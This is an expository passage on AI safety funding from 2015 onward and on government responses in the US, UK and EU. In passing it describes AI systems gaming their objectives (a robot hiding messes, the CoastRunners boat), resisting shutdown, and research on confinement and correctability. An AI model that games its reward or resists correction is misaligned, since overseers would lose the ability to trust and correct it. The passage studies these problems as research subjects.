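Many AI researchers approved of safety work in 2015 but had little incentive to do it themselves. That year donors began to pay for it. The two most important were Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Open Philanthropy was a joint venture of GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

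| Date | Donor | Recipient | Sum | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million, pledged | Research to keep AI beneficial |
| Summer 2015 | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | More awards in the institute's first grant competition |
| December 2015 | Leverhulme Trust | Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | £10 million | Study of the opportunities and challenges of AI |
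| December 2015 | Musk, Altman and others | OpenAI | $1 billion, pledged | AI research that benefits humanity |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | An academic centre for AI safety, led by Russell |
| Early 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million | General support |

Adding up this table would give a misleading total. Most of the $1 billion promised to OpenAI never came. OpenAI later reported that its non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. That money also paid for AI research of every kind, and at the end of 2016 OpenAI probably had only about one full-time-equivalent safety researcher. The Leverhulme centre also covered much more than safety, though about $1.5 million of the trust's money went to Russell over ten years.

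Open Philanthropy had given only about $7.5 million to AI safety by September 2016, most of it to Berkeley, according to the article *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Its 2017 grant to OpenAI was four times as large as all its earlier grants in the area combined, and *Timeline of AI safety* lists another $3.75 million for MIRI that year.

### What the field spent

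In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017), Sebastian Farquhar estimated what safety researchers spent each year rather than what donors had promised them. His estimates were $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017. He counted only organisations explicitly trying to reduce the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. His figures for companies are rough because he guessed how many people worked on safety and multiplied that number by $300,000.

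Farquhar estimates that spending nearly doubled in 2015, before Musk's gift could have had much effect. Grant money usually takes several months to get through university bureaucracies, so he assumed that the institute's grant winners spent nothing that year and 37 percent of their money in 2016. He attributes most of the 2015 growth to MIRI and to the first safety researchers at AI companies. That 37 percent would have been about $2.5 million, more than a third of the field's spending in 2016 and most of the increase over 2015.

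The White House's October 2016 report put unclassified federal spending on AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015, more than 300 times Farquhar's figure for safety. But Farquhar left out computer scientists who worked on subjects such as software verification for reasons other than AI safety, and the federal government funded plenty of that work. If 1 percent of the federal money went to research that would make AI safer, that was $11 million, over three times Farquhar's total.

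### The 2015 competition

Soon after Musk's gift, the Future of Life Institute announced a competition for $6 million of it. According to the institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016), about 300 researchers asked for a total of $105 million, an average of $350,000 each. Sixteen reviewers assessed the applications, and the institute announced 37 awards on 1 July 2015. Of these, 32 were for research projects, with an average grant of about $149,000.

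Howie Lempel, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophes, read the first-round applications to the Future of Life Institute's grant competition. He had help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who would co-write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" the next year. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising projects unfunded. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), it contributed $1,186,000 to fund every proposal in the panel's strongest group. Its staff thought the competition would almost certainly have rejected the extra projects without this money, but expected that some would have found funding elsewhere.

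The extra money also solved an accounting problem. Musk had required the institute to spend his gift evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project costing $300,000 would use that much of the first year's money and leave the same amount unspent in each of the next two years, so the institute could not spend its whole budget if it chose any short projects. Open Philanthropy's grant covered the gaps, and its staff persuaded many applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

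Some applicants from leading institutions, whom Open Philanthropy considered strong, withdrew between the two rounds. Its staff suspected that the grants were too small to justify the effort. The institute had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it capped overhead payments to universities at 15 percent, which confused some applicants. Open Philanthropy thought the withdrawals might explain why cutting-edge subjects such as deep learning were "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. Only two of the published project summaries are mainly about deep learning, and those projects received $141,642 in total.

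Small grants and paperwork are a more likely explanation for the withdrawals than embarrassment, because these researchers had already put their names on a first-round application while newspapers were describing the programme as a defence against robots. Embarrassment may still have played a part, since nobody at Open Philanthropy asked the people who withdrew for their reasons. If small grants and paperwork were the cause, ordinary administrative problems drove away some of the researchers the field most needed.

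### What the 37 awards paid for

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarizes each award. The table below sorts the awards by the problem described in each summary, regardless of the planned method. It lists an award that covers two subjects under the one that takes up more of its summary.

"Goal specification" includes working out what people want, stating it correctly, preventing harmful side effects of a stated goal, and keeping a system correctable if its goal is wrong. Five awards might belong in this category, so they have their own row. Leaving them out gives the lower limit for research on goals, and counting them gives the upper limit.

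| Subject | Awards | Sum | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal specification and value learning: clear cases | 7 | $1,189,689 | 18% |
| Goal specification and value learning: doubtful cases | 5 | $820,050 | 12% |
| Robustness and verification | 9 | $1,397,144 | 21% |
| Transparency | 1 | $200,000 | 3% |
| Economics, law and professional ethics | 6 | $787,292 | 12% |
| Oxford-Cambridge policy centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
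| Autonomous weapons | 1 | $136,918 | 2% |
| Forecasting and strategy | 4 | $293,930 | 4% |
| Training and general workshops | 3 | $379,807 | 6% |
| Total | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% |

The total comes from the list of awards in the Future of Life Institute's annual report, but it is slightly lower than the $7.1 million stated in that report. The institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The institute doesn't explain the differences, which are too small to affect the shares much.

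Russell received $342,727, the largest project grant, to develop AI systems that learn what people want by observing them. One difficulty his team wanted to address was that people can't always achieve what they want. Nobody has cured cancer, for example, but a machine should not conclude that nobody wants to. Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 for a related problem. Inverse reinforcement learning assumed that people act efficiently, so a program that watched someone procrastinate could conclude that she didn't want to finish her work. Evans proposed methods that allow for impulsiveness and bad planning.

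MIRI's main award was $250,000, partly for mathematical models of an agent that does not resist when its programmers try to correct its goals. The chess robot that resists shutdown is an example of the problem. Daniel Weld at the University of Washington received $200,000 to work on stopping planning programs from causing harmful side effects. Long Ouyang's project received $99,750 to study programs that satisfy a request literally but unhelpfully. If someone asks such a program for a word that starts with "a", it may return just "a".

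The two smallest awards among the clear cases went to Paul Christiano and Kaj Sotala. Christiano, then at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study systems that act as a human operator would have if she had been involved in the decision. Such a system could be nearly as safe as one under constant supervision, at much less cost, if it predicts the operator correctly. Sotala received $20,000 to study whether machines can learn moral concepts in the way people do.

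Two of the doubtful awards were for building ethics into machines. Vincent Conitzer at Duke, for example, wanted AI systems to consider rights, promises and family roles as well as consequences. Better moral rules give a machine a better objective in one sense, but much of this work is about which rules are right, which is a different problem from getting a machine to follow its designers' intentions. The other three doubtful projects were about systems whose goals might drift as they learn, systems that might break their constraints by modifying themselves, and AI agents that police other agents, and in all three the original goal could be correct.

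Research on goals therefore received between 18 and 30 percent of the money. Its share of the money for the 32 research projects alone was higher, between 25 and 42 percent, because the policy centre's grant was so large. Part of that grant may also have paid for work on goals. The centre's summary is about policies for governments and companies, but the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the grant as supporting "policy and technical research".

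The second-largest subject among the research projects was robustness and verification, which covers systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions or contain coding mistakes. André Platzer at Carnegie Mellon had already used his verification software to check an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and he received $200,000 to extend the software to AI. All nine projects in this group addressed problems that can occur even when designers choose the right objective, though the summary of Percy Liang's project at Stanford briefly mentions human values.

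When Musk announced his gift, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015) wrote that most of the money would go directly to technical AI research. The institute more or less followed this, awarding $3.6 million, or 54 percent of the total, for work on goals, robustness and transparency.

The only award specifically for research on autonomous weapons went to Heather Roff at the University of Denver, who planned to define what "meaningful human control" of a weapon requires. Her project received 2 percent of the money but a good deal of the attention. A news story that survives as Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* used it as the first example of what the programme would fund. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) said the programme was meant to keep AI off "Skynet's path". It also reported that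 researchers working on value learning wanted machines to learn people's preferences from their body language, a much narrower idea than learning from their behaviour.

### Why Musk gave

Musk said that AI researchers had persuaded him. The announcement, reprinted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing $10 million. The Future of Life Institute also wrote that seeing so much agreement had "moved" him to start the programme.

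This explanation leaves out the earlier steps. Musk was recommending Bostrom's book by the beginning of August 2014. His posts that week were about superintelligence and did not mention robots, but Pasick (2014) reported them under the headline *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. By January 2015 Musk was also an adviser to CSER, which Tallinn had co-founded. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and paid for the whole Puerto Rico conference, which Musk attended.

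CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January, and lists Musk among the signatories. He announced his gift four days later.

The letter plausibly showed Musk that respected researchers would do this kind of work if somebody paid for it. It can't have convinced him that AI was dangerous, because he had already been saying so for five months. Without those researchers, he could have supported MIRI and Bostrom's group but would have had trouble spending $10 million. On this reading, Musk wanted to fund safety research because of the book, and the conference and letter helped him find researchers to fund.

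The press probably had little to do with the gift. Newspapers covered the letter in the few days before it, but Musk had signed the letter and met many of the other signatories. The headlines he made in the autumn may have put some pressure on him, since doing nothing would have looked odd after he had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", but there is no way to check this.

Stories that presented the gift as a defence against robots appeared after it was made, so they could not have caused it. The Christian Science Monitor ran the headline *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* and also used the sentience framing, asking how people could predict a being that had become sentient through human ingenuity. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You* (2015) had a more extreme headline and ended with Musk's own joke about his gift,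 "It's all fun & games until someone loses an I", but it quoted the announcement accurately.

Personal contact also cost little. The Future of Life Institute spent $2.9 million in 2015, 5 percent of it on conferences, mainly the one in Puerto Rico. That suggests the meeting cost no more than about $145,000 that year. The institute counts Musk's $10 million among the meeting's three main results.

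### Why Open Philanthropy gave

Open Philanthropy is a better test of whether publicity brought in money, because Holden Karnofsky was a skeptic who later explained in detail what had changed his mind. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalls first hearing about AI risk in 2007. He found the idea interesting, but many of the people he spoke with considered MIRI's views "wacky" and "silly", and no obvious experts supported them. He assumed experts had good counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish.

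By 2012 Karnofsky had a guess about the main counterargument. He distinguished tools, which give people information and leave the decision to them, from agents, which act on their own to reach a goal. A program that displays possible driving routes is a tool. He thought people could build powerful AI as a tool, and that a badly specified goal would then matter much less because someone would look at the plan before carrying it out.

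Karnofsky began to doubt that experts had an unpublished rebuttal after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked in AI. His friends' colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's subject, or were reluctant to discuss it "for fear of appearing unserious". They did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. His team began investigating the subject in January 2014, four months before Hawking and his co-authors published their article.

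Bostrom's book then changed Karnofsky's mind more than anything else had. He had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was much like MIRI's, though clearer, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received a lot of favourable attention, including from public figures. Russell agreed that matching a machine's values to people's was a problem. Critics responded too, but Karnofsky found their arguments weak, and none of the AI researchers he read used his own argument about tools. By early 2015, the Puerto Rico conference had persuaded him that experts were not keeping a strong rebuttal to themselves, although he noted that the open letter was too general to count as an endorsement of Bostrom.

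Publicity contributed to this indirectly. For Russell's opinion, Karnofsky linked to Russell's reply to an essay Jaron Lanier had written to criticise the growing public fear of AI. That reply helped persuade a funder who would soon give Russell $5.5 million. If nobody had paid attention to Bostrom's book, Karnofsky might have gone on assuming that experts had refuted it.

This is the best evidence that press attention helped bring in money, but it does not show that the evil-robot or sentience framing helped. Karnofsky was persuaded by how well the argument about goals held up after many people had read it. Calmer coverage might have tested that argument just as well if there had been enough of it.

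The attention could also have driven away Open Philanthropy, which looks for causes that other funders neglect. Karnofsky worried in 2015 that the book's success and Musk's gift had made AI safety too popular to need his help. He hired Daniel Dewey, a researcher who had helped run the grant competition, to survey the field. By 2016 Karnofsky had concluded that far too little work was still being done. He had also come to think there was at least a 10 percent chance of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within 20 years, which made the cause more urgent to him. Musk, meanwhile, had moved much of his time and money to OpenAI.

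His account also contains some evidence for the delay claim. As a major funder, he took it as a bad sign that people found AI risk silly, and he did not support the work for about eight years after he first heard of it. But most of those years came before the headlines of 2014, and he doesn't blame films or newspapers for the ridicule. He also had other objections, including that MIRI's staff had unrealistic plans and seriously considered building human-level AI themselves. Karnofsky (2016) concluded in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that experts had been silent because no academic field was responsible for the problem.

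### The Berkeley grant

Open Philanthropy's grant for Russell's centre was the largest single payment for research on goal misspecification in these years. It was nearly three times as large as all the 2015 awards for work on goals combined, even counting the doubtful ones. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* lists the centre's likely research subjects, including learning values from text and video, handling goals that contain vague terms such as "health", and allowing for people's inconsistency.

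Open Philanthropy wanted a place where researchers could learn about safety and build careers in it. It thought that successful efforts to start new fields often included founding academic centres, and it considered Russell more focused on these risks than any equally senior academic it knew of. None of its stated reasons had to do with public fear.

Without the grant, there probably would have been no centre, at least for a while. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American military's research agency DARPA, and the Leverhulme money, but he had committed most of it or soon would. He did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, but competition for those grants was intense and the decision was months away. Open Philanthropy knew of no other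 donor likely to fund the centre.

Even so, $5.5 million over five years is $1.1 million a year, less than the $1.5 million to $2 million Russell thought the centre could use in its first year, and he thought it could eventually use about $7 million. Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast of only a 50 percent chance that, after two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

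### What funders feared from publicity

Funders worried about the coverage even while they benefited from some of it. In a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky wrote that efforts to raise the profile of AI risk could lead to inaccurate media portrayals, and that he believed they already had "to some degree". He thought such portrayals could bring premature regulation, which might slow useful AI or drive research abroad, and that they could also turn researchers who opposed regulation against any discussion of risk.

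He therefore wanted AI experts to choose the projects. Open Philanthropy would not have joined the 2015 competition, he wrote, if its own nontechnical staff had been expected to pick the winners. He also feared that researchers would take safety less seriously if funders promoted particular lines of work without researchers' support. The expert panel partly protected the programme against both problems, although Open Philanthropy later reported that some applicants had doubts about who was on it. Open Philanthropy also thought the competition had made safety research look more legitimate.

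These fears made Karnofsky cautious about funding people to study the misuse of AI, because those researchers would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible and might bring on the regulation he wanted to avoid. He worried less about this with technical research on accidents, including goal misspecification. Sensational coverage may therefore have pushed some of Open Philanthropy's money towards research on goals and away from policy, which is the reverse of what the redirection claim predicts.

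Farquhar noticed a similar caution among safety organisations, writing that few did much public outreach, largely because they were afraid of framing the issues badly. He also estimated that spending on strategy and policy grew more slowly than spending on technical research, though he thought this was mainly because strategy and policy researchers were harder to find and train.

Fear of bad publicity does not seem to have stopped any of the grants in the table. Open Philanthropy listed counterproductive regulation among its reservations about the 2015 competition, and worried that the Future of Life Institute, which relied on volunteers, had no public relations professional. It gave the money anyway and was pleased with the coverage overall. It later gave the institute another $100,000 for general support (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Life Institute General Support*). In 2016, a shortage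 of projects ready for funding, and of senior staff to look for them, held Karnofsky back.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, made the most direct complaint about the evil-robot framing. The institute had received nearly 300 requests for money, and it announced its 37 awards in the week that *Terminator Genisys* opened in cinemas. Tegmark said then that the danger of the Terminator scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". This is a short version of the redirection claim, but he gave no example of a project that had lost funding because of the distraction. The institute also used the film in its press release to make the announcement more newsworthy.

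Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, made a similar complaint in his application. He received $69,000 for a meeting in Washington on AI and jobs, which he hoped would replace the "over-the-top accounts" in the mainstream media. His summary is the only one of the 37 that mentions press coverage.

The article on Silicon Valley donors coined the phrase "Terminator Factor" for the way everyone who discusses AI risk ends up joking about the films. It argued that large, well-publicised gifts would make people take the subject more seriously. Open Philanthropy's impression of the 2015 competition supports this to some extent. Funding may have changed the subject's reputation more than that reputation discouraged funders.

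### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy remained the field's main philanthropic funder after 2017. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of Russell's grant at $11,955,246 over five years, about twice the original sum. In another round, Open Philanthropy recommended $15,700,072 for alignment projects that used deep learning, which few of the 2015 awards had covered. Recipients included Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, whose 2015 award had funded a study of automated trading.

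The sums are now much larger. In 2025 Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving that November) invited applications for about $40 million of technical safety research, nearly four times Musk's original pledge. Governments have also become important funders. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from backers including the Canadian government, charities, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic.

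No published total for these years is as detailed as Farquhar's. Birnbaum's rough estimate of a few hundred million dollars for AI safety in 2026 implies at least a thirtyfold increase since 2016, if "a few hundred million" means $200 million or more. The estimate also covers more than research on goals. The largest uncertainty is how much AI companies spend on their own safety teams. In 2017, Farquhar guessed this amount from conversations about a handful of researchers, and estimated that companies paid for about a third of technical safety work. Companies now employ far more safety researchers but still don't publish comparable accounts of what those teams cost.

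## What policymakers heard and what they did

Private donors gave AI safety a few million dollars a year, less than even a small share of the federal budget for AI research. If officials had ignored goal misspecification because they thought AI risk was about evil robots or sentience, the field could have lost more funding than it would from any donor's doubts.

Politicians knew the films. At a Senate hearing in November 2016, the chairman asked when Skynet would go online. His question alone doesn't show whether the framing affected research. Judging that also requires knowing how the experts answered him and what the government did afterwards.

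### The White House consultation

In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held five public workshops on AI. One, in Pittsburgh on 28 June, was entirely about safety and control. Dario Amodei spoke there the same month he and his colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so officials heard about reward hacking from a researcher who worked on it.

Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, which co-hosted the workshop, recommended extensive testing, in which developers would list possible bad outcomes and write a special test for each. This would catch the tile robot if somebody thought to look under the covers, but reward hacking often happens in ways that nobody listed.

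The White House also asked for written comments and received 161. MIRI published excerpts from those that discussed safety or the long term, which show the range of opinion but not how common each view was. In one, Andrew Critch of MIRI addressed the weakness in Moore's method. He wrote that computer security teams spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems because they have learned that intelligent opponents find loopholes. He thought machine learning researchers had less of this habit because their field had advanced by building things to see what happened.

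Nick Bostrom's submission for the Future of Humanity Institute was more specific. It listed four research topics as "shovel ready", a phrase officials normally use for construction projects that can start at once. The topics were scalable oversight, reward hacking, value learning and the problem of interruption, which the institute had studied with DeepMind.

None of the four depends on a machine becoming malicious or conscious, and each came with a reference to published work. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI had also suggested public funding for research on learning what people want. Officials who read these submissions could therefore turn the researchers' argument into a grant programme.

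Other submissions discussed the popular scenarios. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, doubted that a "runaway malevolent AI" was possible and advised officials not to discuss AI in alarming terms. He wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and "high-school debate clubs". But he also quoted the Future of Life Institute's advice to support safety research, seemingly with approval, and praised OpenAI for showing that private organisations were ahead of the government on these questions. He did not call for a federal programme, apparently because others were already doing the work.

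Manuel Beltran of Boeing took the danger more seriously but described it in more human terms. He reported a proposal to teach advanced machines to "like" humanity, and said researchers would need training data for this. The research he wanted was fairly close to value learning, so his request was relevant even though his description resembles the sentience framing.

### The October report

On 12 October 2016, the White House published its conclusions in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. The council described a scenario in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones until people can no longer understand or control them and, in the worst case, humanity becomes extinct. It added that this scenario had "long been the subject of science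 fiction stories" and that influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to it. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

The council gave reasons other than film robots for its position, although those sentences could suggest that films had led the White House to dismiss the subject. It agreed with most private-sector experts that AI as capable as a person across all tasks was at least decades away. It also argued that the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The government should deal with existing risks to security, privacy and safety, and pay for research on "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed".

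This argument works well for reward hacking, which already occurred in simple systems, so studying it would help with both present and future AI. It works less well for shutdown avoidance, because most programs in 2016 could not plan far enough ahead to avoid being shut down. An agency that funded only work on existing faults would have had little reason to fund research on it. The council's wording still allowed for such research, and MIRI called the report "very promising".

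The report also quoted the five problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" at length, including the robot that covers up messes. The council summarised them as the single question of how to give intelligent machines common sense. It gave the example of a robot that is very good at finding dirt but doesn't know to keep a wet mop away from an electrical outlet.

Common sense would help with the mop, where the robot lacks information about the danger, but not necessarily with the tiles, because a robot could have the information that its owner wants clean tiles and still earn more points by covering them. The council had quoted a good description of goal misspecification but attributed the problem to ignorance. Steven Pinker had also expected common sense to solve it, so people could make this mistake without believing in evil robots.

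Officials came closer to this problem when they discussed unfairness. The report called it a misconception that complex algorithms always do what their designers choose. It used computer scientist Moritz Hardt's example of a program that learns to detect false names on a website. False names are often fanciful, so a first name that appears only once is suspicious. But people from a small ethnic group may also have first names that appear only once.

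Suppose that among 1,000 accounts, 40 have false names and 20 belong to members of a minority using their real names, and these 60 names are the only unique ones. A program that flags every unique name classifies 980 accounts correctly, while one that flags nothing classifies 960 correctly. If its designers score it only on accuracy, the program will flag the unique names and put every member of the minority under suspicion, even if the designers aren't prejudiced. The score reflects how many mistakes the program makes, but not who is harmed by them, much as Russell's incomplete objectives leave out something people care about.

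The White House understood that a system could do harm without malice, and it considered the problem urgent when the harm was discrimination. In two of its 23 recommendations, it asked federal agencies to check that AI systems used in decisions about individuals were effective and fair.

Only one recommendation was about AI safety as a field. It was that AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies should develop "a mature field of AI safety engineering", but it assigned no agency to pay for this. Another was that the government should prioritise basic and long-term AI research, but it did not mention safety.

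In three more recommendations, the council asked officials to follow AI's progress at home and abroad, and companies to tell the government when important milestones were likely. Researchers had suggested several signs that general AI might be approaching, including a robot that could do the full range of housework as well as a person can.

President Obama gave the reason for monitoring in a *Wired* interview that autumn, which MIRI quotes. He said "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk", and that it would be prudent to have benchmarks to show when general intelligence was approaching. He thought people would then see it coming, perhaps over several decades, and "figure it out". Meanwhile, he had told his national security advisers to worry more about nearer dangers.

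Obama treated concern about superintelligence as a reason to watch for it. Monitoring costs little, and it would be enough if researchers could solve the remaining problems after a warning. Bostrom argued that they might not have time, so work should start early.

### The research plan and federal money

The White House also published NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* with the report. NITRD is the programme that coordinates federal research on computing. The plan used the term "goal misspecification" and explained that human goals are hard to translate into computer instructions, so the goals programmed into a system "may not match the goals that were intended by the programmer".

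That is almost exactly the safety researchers' definition, but the plan's footnote for the list it appears in cites a March 2015 presentation on the Defense Department's roadmap for autonomous systems, so the term may have reached the White House through military engineers rather than through Bostrom or MIRI. Another footnote, on the need for more safety research, cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the research priorities from the Puerto Rico conference.

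The plan called for additional investment in five areas of safety and security: explaining what systems do, building trust, verification, defence against attacks, and "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". For the last of these, it described software that might eventually rewrite itself, and asked for four kinds of research:

| Research the plan asked for | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Self-monitoring | Check that a system still behaves as its designers originally intended |
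| Confinement | Keep a system from getting out while people evaluate it |
| Value learning | Infer the values, goals or intentions of users |
| Resistant value frameworks | Ensure that a system can't change its values when it modifies itself |

Of the plan's four approaches, value learning is the one directly relevant to goal misspecification. The other three could preserve or contain a bad objective but not correct it. The plan discussed all four under self-modifying systems, which made value learning look like preparation for a distant future. Two months later, the boat in CoastRunners needed a better objective even though it could not rewrite its own code.

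Even so, after more than two years of headlines, a federal research plan named the problem, defined it correctly and called for research on one of the main proposed solutions. This is strong evidence that the popular framings did not keep the problem off the government's agenda.

Funding followed more slowly. The plan offered a framework for investment, but agencies still had to create programmes and choose projects. DARPA had asked for proposals on explainable AI in August 2016, two months before the plan appeared, so the plan can't have prompted that request. In 2017 DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a programme on verifying systems that continue to learn. Both programmes matched parts of the plan, but they focused more on understanding and checking systems than on choosing their objectives.

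In 2023, seven years after the period covered here, the National Science Foundation launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme specifically about the safety of machine learning systems, with some of the money coming from Open Philanthropy. Some government money was available earlier. Russell already had DARPA funding in 2016, and researchers could apply for grants to work on learning people's preferences under ordinary headings such as robotics.

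Timing probably explains some of the delay. The Obama administration had about three months left when it published the plan, and the next administration had its own priorities. But the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) carried over text from both the 2016 plan and a 2019 revision. Federal agencies had a written reason to fund safety research throughout these years, regardless of press coverage.

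### "When Skynet goes online"

On 30 November 2016, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Sen. Ted Cruz, 2016) describes it as the first hearing in Congress solely about AI. *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2016) had described plans for a broad overview, including "effects on commerce", so safety was unlikely to be the main subject.

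The news site Route Fifty reported that Cruz began by asking how concerned people should be about AI in general. Then, "in a nod to Terminator", he asked, "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" He also asked whether Musk was right to worry about "summoning the demon", according to *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”*, an account by the Computing Research Association, which represents computer science departments and laboratories.

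Eric Horvitz of Microsoft replied that Hollywood had encouraged a lot of exaggeration and that current technology was nowhere near Skynet. But he also said, according to Route Fifty, that it would help to work now on basic questions such as how to stop systems from changing their own programming. CRA reports that he thought it useful to imagine what could go wrong in order to prevent it.

The other witnesses were similarly calm. Moore compared existing systems to "idiot savants" that could search only where people told them to. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness*. All of them agreed that there was no imminent threat but that people should start thinking about the problem.

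Cruz's question led to a short discussion of safety that might not have happened otherwise. The discussion was probably not very informative. None of the three accounts records a witness explaining how a harmless-looking instruction could produce a dangerous result. Horvitz had written the year before about a self-driving car that takes "as quickly as possible" too literally, and that example would have been a good answer to a senator who had only heard of Skynet.

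The written testimony did mention the research. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman told the senators that engineers had built the internet with security as an afterthought and that people were still dealing with the consequences. He wanted AI developers to consider safety from the start, and described "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as "a roadmap for safety research".

But Brockman did not ask the government to fund that research. He made six recommendations:

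- maintain or increase funding for basic AI research
- train more academics
- bring people from other professions into the field
- organise competitions that test systems in realistic conditions
- gather information about the field's progress
- discuss with companies what the government needs to monitor

The last of these was his only recommendation under the heading of safety, security and ethics. But his colleague Goodfellow had suggested public funding to the White House four months earlier.

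Cruz's joke can't explain the omission, because the witnesses submitted their written statements before the hearing. Embarrassment also seems unlikely, since Brockman named the safety paper openly. Perhaps he expected a general increase in research funding to help safety too, or thought senators were more interested in economic competition. He told them that Chinese teams had won the top categories of an image recognition contest that year, and ended by forecasting that AI could double economic growth rates.

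*Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* (Moore, 2016) focused on the shortage of skilled people. Moore estimated that a computer science graduate with expert AI training added $5 million to $10 million to a company's profits, and he suggested special grants to keep the 100 best researchers in universities. He mentioned "provable AI safety" once, in a list of advances that universities had already made, alongside emotion detection and spoken dialogue systems. A senator could have concluded from this list that AI safety was largely solved.

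According to CRA, the recommendation the senators heard most often was to invest in basic research. The witnesses with the best opportunity to request safety funding asked for other things, and had decided to before anyone mentioned Skynet. The hearing therefore gives little support to the view that talk of killer robots diverted money from safety.

### Reports from London and Brussels

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) on the same day as the White House report. The committee had also heard from safety researchers. Its *Oral evidence* (2016) lists a joint written submission from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Cambridge centre, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Priorities Project.

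The committee's conclusions mainly concerned more immediate problems. Oxford Martin School (2016), whose researchers had given evidence, emphasised the report's call for AI systems to be transparent, unbiased and accountable. *Back to the future* (2016), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, also describes a proposal for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to develop principles for governing the technology.

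Tania Mathias, the committee's interim chair, tried to reassure people in the press release, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016). She said AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars*, and that current systems had narrow roles such as recognising speech. She was right, but a narrow system can also have the wrong objective. The committee mainly complained that the government had no strategy for teaching people the skills they would need or for dealing with AI's social and ethical effects. The government replied in January 2017.

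The European Parliament gave fiction a more prominent place. In May 2016, Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, presented a draft report on legal rules for robots that opened with Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague and other artificial beings from myth and literature. The report cited Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as rules for designers to follow. It also recommended that designers include kill switches.

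The most controversial proposal was to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", a legal status under which they could be responsible for making good the damage they caused. The purpose was to settle who pays when a robot causes damage, and the proposal appeared alongside ideas such as compulsory insurance. Legal personhood does not imply feelings, since companies have it too, although the proposal sounds like the sentience framing.

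Even so, the name and the literary opening made the proposal easy to misunderstand. In a 2018 open letter to the European Commission, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics argued that the idea overestimated what robots could do and reflected a view of them distorted by science fiction and sensational announcements. This is the clearest case in these years of fictional images becoming an issue in a legislative proposal. However, the dispute was about liability law, and there is no sign that it reduced funding for research on goal misspecification.

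Delvaux's draft also warned that AI might surpass human intelligence within a few decades and threaten people's ability to control it. The resolution that Parliament adopted in February 2017 kept the draft's references to fiction but cut most of this warning, leaving only a brief statement that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

### How much the famous names mattered

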